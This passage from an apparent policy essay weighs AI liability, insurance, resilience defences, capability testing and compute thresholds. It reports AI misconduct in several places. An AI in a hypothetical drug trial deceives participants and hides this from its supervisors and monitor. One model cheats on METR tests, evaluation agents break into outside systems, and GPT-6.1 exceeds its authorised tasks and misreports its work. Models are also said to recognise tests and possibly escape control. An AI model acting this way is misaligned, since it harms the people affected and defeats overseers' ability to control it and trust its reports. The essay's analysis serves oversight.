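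In his example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives or pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug then injures 100 participants. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each injured participant receives a further $20 million.

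This sum fully reflects the risk only if deploying such a system always leads to a near miss that ends in court. If that happened one time in ten, developers would expect to pay $200 million for each $2 billion risk, so courts would have to award $20 billion in each case to make up the difference. Raising awards stops working once they exceed what the developer owns. The owners of the trillion-dollar developer bear $10 billion of the $50 billion yearly risk, which leaves $40 billion a year for punitive damages to recover. Even if each award took everything the company owned, a near miss would have to come to court at least once every 25 years on average to recover that much.

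Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warning shots are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either. There is some reason to worry about the first, though, because a system that behaved well until it could escape human control would give no warning.

American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's actual loss. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice, but courts are reluctant to award large multiples because of the constitutional right to due process, which an ordinary statute cannot override.

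The award also depends on the 0.2% estimate. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% would award a tenth as much, and expert witnesses could probably defend either figure. Weil replies that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk has to estimate its size, and that a jury does so after a system has failed, when there is more evidence. That is a fair answer to someone who wants regulators to weigh costs and benefits precisely. But an official who requires a company to protect its model's parameters from theft can rely on a much rougher estimate than a court that has to set damages.

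Lawyers who take AI risk seriously also disagree about how easily people should be able to win these cases. Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Negligence would make it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, a standard it can usually meet by following established safety practices. Weil considers negligence inadequate because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and only a company that expects to pay even when it has been careful has a reason to look for better methods.

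Weil was answering *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), in which Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung worried that strict liability might hinder innovation. They saw lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators took over. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that developers bring to other people, but he would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

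Ramakrishnan's main objection applies to liability in general. A developer that tests thoroughly for a danger produces documents that victims' lawyers can later show to a jury, and it can avoid producing them by not testing. Lawsuits may therefore discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though the public depends on them to discover those risks. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects "perverse", and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

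Strict liability should reduce this problem, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The punitive damages Weil proposes would bring it back, since a company's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be the best evidence of how much to award.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would not be allowed to deploy a model unless it could afford a policy or persuade investors to put up enough capital. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation in advance. In effect, an insurer or investor would give prior approval instead of an official, and somebody would still have to measure the model's capabilities to set the amount of cover.

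Liability would still not cover some harms. If Meta released an open-weight model and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court might hold Meta liable. But no court would hold Meta liable if Chinese companies learned from the model and began to catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a system that caused a disaster. Weil accepts that open-weight releases may need direct regulation, and that developers may need both rules and government help to protect their models from foreign intelligence services. His scheme also cannot make a developer pay if the developer has no assets in a country that will enforce the judgment.

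### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this effect, by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover anyone who ignores its safety standards.

Trout has collected cases in which insurers reduced risk and cases in which they did not. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. One study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, though those who volunteered were already safer than average. Pollution insurance appears to reduce catastrophic accidents such as oil spills, but it sometimes does more harm than good for small, frequent releases. Some cyber insurers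 have reduced their customers' liability without improving security, by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden.

Trout concludes that insurers are most useful when they cover a few large customers against rare and very costly accidents. An insurer with a single $1 billion policy can afford to send engineers to inspect the company, but one with 10,000 policies of $100,000 each cannot inspect every customer. Trout's conditions fit frontier AI quite well. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, although he is open about the failures.

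Trout does not expect the market to produce such insurance unaided. He suggests a law requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. If an accident at one company raised the premiums of all the others, each would have a reason to object to a reckless competitor. They could also share the cost of safety research. Trout would not let a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary, since the company would then be checking its own work. A mutual has a milder version of the same problem, because its members have good reason to stop one of them from cutting corners but less reason to impose an expensive precaution that none of them has taken.

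The precedent is nuclear power. In the industry's early days no insurer would cover a reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to a system in which plant operators must buy insurance, their liability is capped, and the public bears most of any loss above the cap. Insurers pool their money to provide the cover. If an accident costs more than the plant's own policy will pay, other reactor operators must contribute. The insurers inspect plants and adjust each plant's premium according to its engineering. They also keep staff ready to pay victims quickly after an accident.

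Nuclear insurers do useful work, but operators have always needed a government licence too, and Congress strengthened the safety rules in 1974. The industry's good record since then therefore does not show that insurance can replace prior approval.

Weil dislikes the nuclear model because it limits liability. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators can require it and the limit does little damage. Nobody knows what to require of AI developers, so Weil wants them to bear as much of the worst risk as possible. A limit could relieve them of most of it. If Congress limited the trillion-dollar developer's liability to $20 billion and required it to insure that amount, the owners' expected cost would fall from $10 billion a year to $200 million. Trout, who favours a limit for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, puts less weight on what owners stand to lose. He thinks that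 overconfident founders, and managers who expect to move on in a few years, give little thought to a remote chance of bankruptcy but do notice a premium due this year. Both could be right about how people respond to risk, in which case a limit is a bad idea unless the insurer's inspectors are very good.

Insurance of this kind covers accidents. Nobody can insure an attack they intend to commit, and Trout says that "insurers will never replace the police". A developer might still be liable for carelessly helping an attacker, but existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which include much of what governments fear most from AI.

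### The insurance market in 2026

The insurance now available is small compared with these risks. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026) reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from errors by AI models. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, 20 times that limit. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover for these liabilities, but that nobody sells it.

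Businesses that merely use AI often cannot tell whether their insurance covers it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude it. Insurers have begun to prepare exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026) cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for commercial general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it, but few insurers have used theirs yet. Those that do may lose business, because Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposes one.

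Insurance policies written specifically for AI also have gaps. Some cover only a named model that the customer uses for a declared purpose. Others exclude any "black-box" system that the customer cannot explain. Taken literally, that would exclude every frontier model. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

Even a small policy can do some good. Insurers often run simulated tests before they agree to cover a model, and a company that fails them learns about problems it needs to fix. But an insurer that would pay at most $50 million will look for errors that could cost it $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend months finding out whether the model could help start a pandemic, because it would lose the same amount whether the damage came to $50 million or $5 trillion.

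Some people in the industry want the US government to provide a backstop that pays for losses above what insurers can cover. If the backstop were free, taxpayers would bear the worst risks and developers would have even less reason to reduce them. Trout suggests that the government charge each developer a premium based on its risk, which would work like a tax on that risk. That would be much better, but officials would have to examine each developer's models closely to set the premium, so the government would need many of the same testers that prior approval requires.

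People can also support AI insurance for reasons unrelated to catastrophes. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants policymakers to help build a market in which insurance speeds up the use of AI. Cover for everyday mistakes may well persuade a cautious business to buy an AI system, but it might not make the system's developer more careful about rare disasters.

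### Defences that still work when a filter fails

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also doubt that a model can reliably refuse to help criminals, because it seldom has enough context. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketer or a fraudster. The recipient's email provider can judge better, because it can see the sender's address and where the links lead. They fear that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile by making it depend heavily on those companies' safeguards.

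On this view, the important defences are outside the model. If a hospital has repaired a flaw in its software, an attacker cannot use that flaw, whichever model found it. If a company that makes DNA to order refuses to produce a dangerous sequence, it does not matter whether the design came from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. Such defences therefore help against open-weight models and foreign developers that a national filter does not cover. Koonin wants public money spent on them.

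These arguments do not justify giving up filtering, which can be combined with downstream defences. In the first illustration of a filter, about half of the dangerous systems got through. If downstream defences then prevented 80% of the resulting disasters, only about a tenth of the dangerous systems would cause one. This assumes that the defences do not tend to fail against the same systems that fool the filter. A model clever enough to hide its abilities from testers may also be clever enough to disguise a dangerous DNA sequence. Kolt, who calls his approach "algorithmic preparedness", recommends a portfolio that combines filtering with other varied measures that are unlikely to fail together. He also wants regulators to keep experimenting with new measures and to favour ones they can scale up quickly.

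Speed is a greater difficulty. If Linux's maintainers could fix 30 flaws a week, they would need almost 20 weeks to fix the 588 new ones that GPT-6 Cyber helped to exploit. Many hospitals and factories would take longer to install the repairs. OpenAI gave defenders some of that time by limiting the model to vetted customers. If a company had published an equally capable model for anyone to download, attackers could have started using it on the first day.

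There is less time to respond to a biological threat. An outbreak that began with 100 infections and doubled every week would pass a million in just over 13 weeks. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, which was extraordinarily fast. Defences such as stocks of good masks, better ventilation and routine testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses would therefore have to be in place before a new pathogen appeared. They would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon, because natural pandemics happen too.

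Resilience is harder to define for loss of control. Better computer security would make it more difficult for an escaped system to spread, and data centres can prepare to shut down equipment quickly. Beyond these measures, nobody knows what would protect people from such a system the way a vaccine protects them from a disease.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capabilities take a long time to have large effects in the real world. That is probably right about most of the economy, where companies have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before a new tool is much use, and it is reassuring about job losses. Slow adoption is worrying for cybersecurity, though, because attackers face fewer such obstacles than the organisations they target. A criminal gang can try a new model the day it comes out, while the hospital it attacks may need a budget, a contractor and scheduled downtime to update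 its systems.

### How much of this needs a law

Very little of this programme would happen without government. Legislators would have to impose strict liability if courts did not, and only they could make insurance compulsory. A DNA company that screens its orders loses customers to any competitor that does not, so screening works properly only if every supplier has to do it. Hospitals and water companies have known for years that they should update their software faster, and many will need money or a legal duty before they do. Defenders need to hear about a dangerous capability before attackers can use it, so developers must tell someone what their unreleased models can do. Kolt offers his principles as a guide to writing regulation.

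Supporters of this view can do without an official who decides whether each model may be released. That would avoid many false alarms, and a captured regulator would have fewer favours to grant. But downstream defences take time to build, and sometimes holding a model back is the only way to get that time. The developer may choose to wait, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-6 Cyber, or an insurer may refuse to cover the launch. If neither happens, a policy that relies on resilience would need someone with the authority to order a delay.

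## Can a dangerous system be recognised in time?

An official can order a useful delay only after somebody has recognised that a model is dangerous. The usual method is a dangerous-capability test, in which testers give the model a task that stands in for part of a catastrophe, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and see whether it succeeds. They often switch off the safeguards that customers would encounter, because someone who stole the model could do the same.

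### Why a pass proves less than a failure

Testers can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability by seeing it complete the task, but they can't rule the ability out if it fails, because it might have succeeded with different instructions, better tools or more time. Once the model is on sale, millions of people can try other instructions and better tools, and some will keep trying for longer than the testers did.

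The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem with Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the designers planted no way in. They spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours.

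Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but more slowly. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* gives its median time as 42.6 hours. Testers who stopped every run after a day would have seen it fail more often than succeed, and might have judged it fairly safe. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its tests showed.

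An alarming test result can establish that a model has an ability, but someone still has to judge how likely that ability is to cause harm. In AISI's test, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended, and the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's caution that a real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders.

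### Tests that run out of range

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of software tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. In June it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those attempts.

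| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | — |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. For scale, 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol about level with an existing Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest.

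METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably the best judgement anyone outside OpenAI could make. But a regulator would most need a reliable test for a model that departs from the trend, and the trend is a poor guide to such a model.

Time horizons are imprecise even when a model doesn't cheat. In March, METR (2026) explained a correction that had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the times recorded for humans, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a law applied to every model with a horizon above 20 hours, an error of that size could mean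 that a model measured at 20 hours had a true horizon of about 9 or 46 hours.

The trend is steadier, as the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. These tests can therefore give a government a fair idea of how fast to prepare, even when they can't show whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. The trend still needs careful interpretation, because equal proportional increases may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

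In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

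Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, and finds that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. He explains that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon replace whole research teams. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

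Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI saw more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to passages Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Whether AI helps a novice in the laboratory

It is harder to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because much of the difficulty lies in practical laboratory work. A model can answer expert questions about viruses and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

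*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Of these, 77 people, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each person was in.

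Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping.

These results are good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months, but much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

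The partial results point towards a modest benefit from AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. The researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The trial doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would perform. Companies have since released much more capable models, and people have had another year to learn to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The participants also had advantages that a terrorist might lack, including a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and models without the usual safety classifiers. They never had to combine the tasks into one project.

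Evidence of this quality also takes months to produce. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. A regulator that required a similar trial before every release would delay each model by about eight months.

### What it costs to assume the worst

Because firm evidence takes so long to gather, developers often set a low threshold for extra safeguards as a precaution. This catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. If every new frontier model meets the threshold, regulators can no longer use it to tell which ones are dangerous.

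A low threshold is easier to justify when crossing it triggers a light safeguard rather than a ban, because false alarms then do less harm. Suppose ten models reach the threshold and only one would help a terrorist. Withholding all ten for six months would delay nine of them needlessly. Releasing them with filters on dangerous biological questions would be much less disruptive, mainly annoying students and scientists whose questions were refused.

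Even a filter can seriously hinder legitimate cybersecurity work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on GPT-6.2. The company admits that this limits some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Some of the people blocked by these restrictions would have fixed the flaws they found.

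OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra produced a working attack in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Those 15 are useful to testers because a test that every new model passes can't show which model is more dangerous.

### When the incidents of 2026 happened

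A check at release would have come too late for several of the year's most serious incidents, which happened before customers got the models. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, and they compromised other outside accounts, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches that happened during training or testing.

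On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. An outside regulator would hardly have been quicker, but it could have required in advance that such an alarm stop the run automatically.

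In July the test itself led to the harm, so requiring more tests without requiring safer places to run them could make such accidents more common. Rules on containment and monitoring would have to apply from the start of training.

Release checks still matter for misuse, which companies may find harder to detect than an accident in their own laboratories. Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack that kept some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions down for days. Whoever carried it out needed access to a capable model, and a release decision can affect who has that access.

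Pre-release tests can also finish only days before the release. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model within a week, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. The publication date probably mattered little to OpenAI, which had already rated the model Critical and restricted its use. But most of the organisations that might need stronger defences learned of the result two weeks after the launch.

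They still had some warning. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the same ability during 2027. He advises organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### Dangers that developers caught themselves

In September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

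Tests have more often led to a restricted release, as with Anthropic's Mythos in the spring. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations. Both companies also publish system cards, which report a model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research as well as the company's own. So developers can recognise some dangers in time, and have given up sales because of what they found.

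Developers can also choose a test that misses the problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that in its own simulations, AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Both findings can be correct because the tests used different tasks. A regulator that saw only OpenAI's result might have thought the company had solved the problem.

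Less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1, for failing to stay within its permitted scope. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. Infobae reports that the new models leave out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra when they describe their work, and that OpenAI is investigating why. OpenAI may well have corrected the worst faults of GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't easily check, partly because press reports did not identify the two safety evaluations on which GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor.

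### What an outside authority would have known

An authority that relied on the reports companies publish at release could have missed GPT-6.1, because OpenAI never released it. The authority would have needed access to the model, or to the staff's results, during development to learn what OpenAI's staff knew.

Outside evaluators sometimes get such access, but the company sets the terms. OpenAI gave METR Sol's raw reasoning, information about internal incidents, and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. But OpenAI could legally stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It adds that testing a model before release can't establish whether the company's own monitoring still works, because checking that requires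 deep access to internal systems.

METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn with better access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, including three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training since July.

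The published version still leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Outsiders will find her claim hard to check without the missing material. A government could require companies to show it everything, even if it had to keep some of the material secret.

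Developers' safety frameworks would have been a poor substitute for access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development. Someone who had read only OpenAI's framework probably could not have predicted whether the company would withhold GPT-6.1.

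These scores measure written commitments, and a company may take more care than it has promised. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. But a company that matched the best of the 12 companies' commitments on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Developers could therefore tell regulators much more in advance about how they would respond to a worrying result.

### How to measure the detection rate

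A blind trial could measure how often evaluators miss dangerous models and how often they raise false alarms. An independent body would collect versions of AI models, some with a dangerous ability already confirmed by long, thorough testing and some without it. Evaluators would then examine them in the time they normally get before a release, without knowing which were which.

Evaluators could run the trial twice, first with an outside authority's access and then with the developer's full access. The difference in results would show how much a regulator loses by being outside the company. Officials could rely on testing finished models if the difference were small, but would have a strong case for placing their own staff inside the company if it were large.

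Proving that evaluators are excellent would take a very large trial. Identifying 20 dangerous versions out of 20 would show, with 95% confidence, only that their detection rate was above about 86%. To show that it was above 99%, they would have to identify about 300 without a miss. There are not that many frontier models, and versions of the same model probably have similar weaknesses. Showing that evaluators are unreliable would be much easier. If they missed eight out of 20, a pass would be almost worthless as a reason to release a model.

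Biology evaluations would also need new laboratory trials with current models and more participants. Evaluators in every field could follow AISI's example and publish predictions that later results can prove wrong. These steps would not measure how well evaluators find abilities that nobody has thought to look for. Most of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored close to zero on plans to identify unknown risks.

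## Do the dangerous systems come under the rules at all?

Regulators test only the models that a law covers, so even excellent tests do little good if most dangerous models are exempt. Frontier laws mainly use a compute threshold to decide which models to cover. A rule applies to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### The thresholds in force

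The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that the model should be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for reasons such as its abilities or number of users. California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and doesn't let officials add models below it.

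California narrows its rules further with a revenue test. A developer that has passed 10²⁶ FLOP but earns no more than $500 million a year must still report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. Revenue is a poor measure of danger in this industry, because investors will fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without a product. That much money would pay for a training run well above California's threshold.

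*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by what a model can do and sets no threshold for computation. This definition will not go out of date as training improves. But a regulator using it would have to test a model to learn whether the rules applied, and a developer that wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason not to test its models thoroughly.

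### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, that takes about 1.3 years. Even at the slower rate, a model that only just comes under California's law in December 2026 could be matched by early 2029 by one that took a tenth of the computation. The newer model would be outside California's law and right at the EU's threshold.

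Nobody knows precisely how fast the computation needed for a given performance is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Later estimates that combine many benchmarks are higher, at around sixfold a year.

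*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect slower erosion. It found that most algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 came from the switch to the transformer, a design whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small models improved much more slowly than the usual figures imply. Someone trying to stay below a threshold has to train a smaller model, so the slower rate may be the relevant one. But these estimates mostly leave out distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. They also don't measure dangerous abilities directly, and skill in virology may not follow the same trend as skill in predicting text.

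The erosion of a fixed compute threshold matters more for some dangers than for others. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus would be as dangerous in 2030 as now, even if it took far less computation to train by then, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more of the models with that ability. Loss of control is more likely to start with the most capable model at the time. A fixed threshold will still cover the largest training runs, which have been growing several-fold a year.

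Legislators could lower the threshold. To keep up at threefold a year, California would have to cut its threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴ in a little over four years. By then the rule would probably apply to hundreds of models, nearly all of them harmless. The revenue test would spare most of their developers, but it would also spare a small company whose model was dangerous. SB 53 does at least require California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

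### When anyone can download a comparable model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July AISI found that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, came out in November. If the same lag holds, a comparable open-weight model will be public between March and June 2027. The British government also expects open-weight models to gain this ability that year.

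Efficiency gains alone can't explain such a short lag. If efficiency triples each year, the computation needed falls by only about 31% in four months. The developers who catch up must also be copying methods, distilling the leading models or using nearly as much computation. In the last case, their models are still above the EU's threshold, and the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. The Act also counts publishing a model's weights for download as putting it on the market. A Chinese laboratory that did so would probably have the same duties under the Act as OpenAI, though the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe.

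People who modify an open-weight model are harder to cover. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests might take less than a thousandth of that.

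Once the weights of a comparable model are public, a rule that makes OpenAI or Anthropic refuse a request stops only the people who can't or won't use the open model. That may still be a lot of people, since running a very large model takes expensive chips and most users would rather pay someone to host it, but it won't include a well-funded criminal group.

The delay before that point can be very valuable. At the rate of 30 repairs a week used earlier in the Linux example, maintainers could fix about 520 of the 588 new flaws in four months, at least in the latest version, before attackers could use an open model to find them. The same four months would help much less against a biological weapon if nobody used them to stockpile masks or improve ventilation. A constant danger that starts four months late does only about 3% less harm over ten years.

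A rule on a developer also covers dangers that don't depend on what others have published. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and requiring it to contain them better would have been just as useful if a rival had already released an equally capable model.

### What an outsider can see of a training run

Whether Koonin is right that AI development leaves no outward sign depends on the size of the training run. The table compares his example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented computers, with larger runs. It assumes each run lasts 100 days and uses chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice), draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and rent for $2.50 an hour. It also assumes Koonin's model is trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), using six operations per parameter per token.

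| Training run | Chips | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koonin's example, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,800 | 2.5 megawatts | $11 million |
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $17 million |
| California threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $170 million |
| Ten times California's threshold, 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | $1.7 billion |

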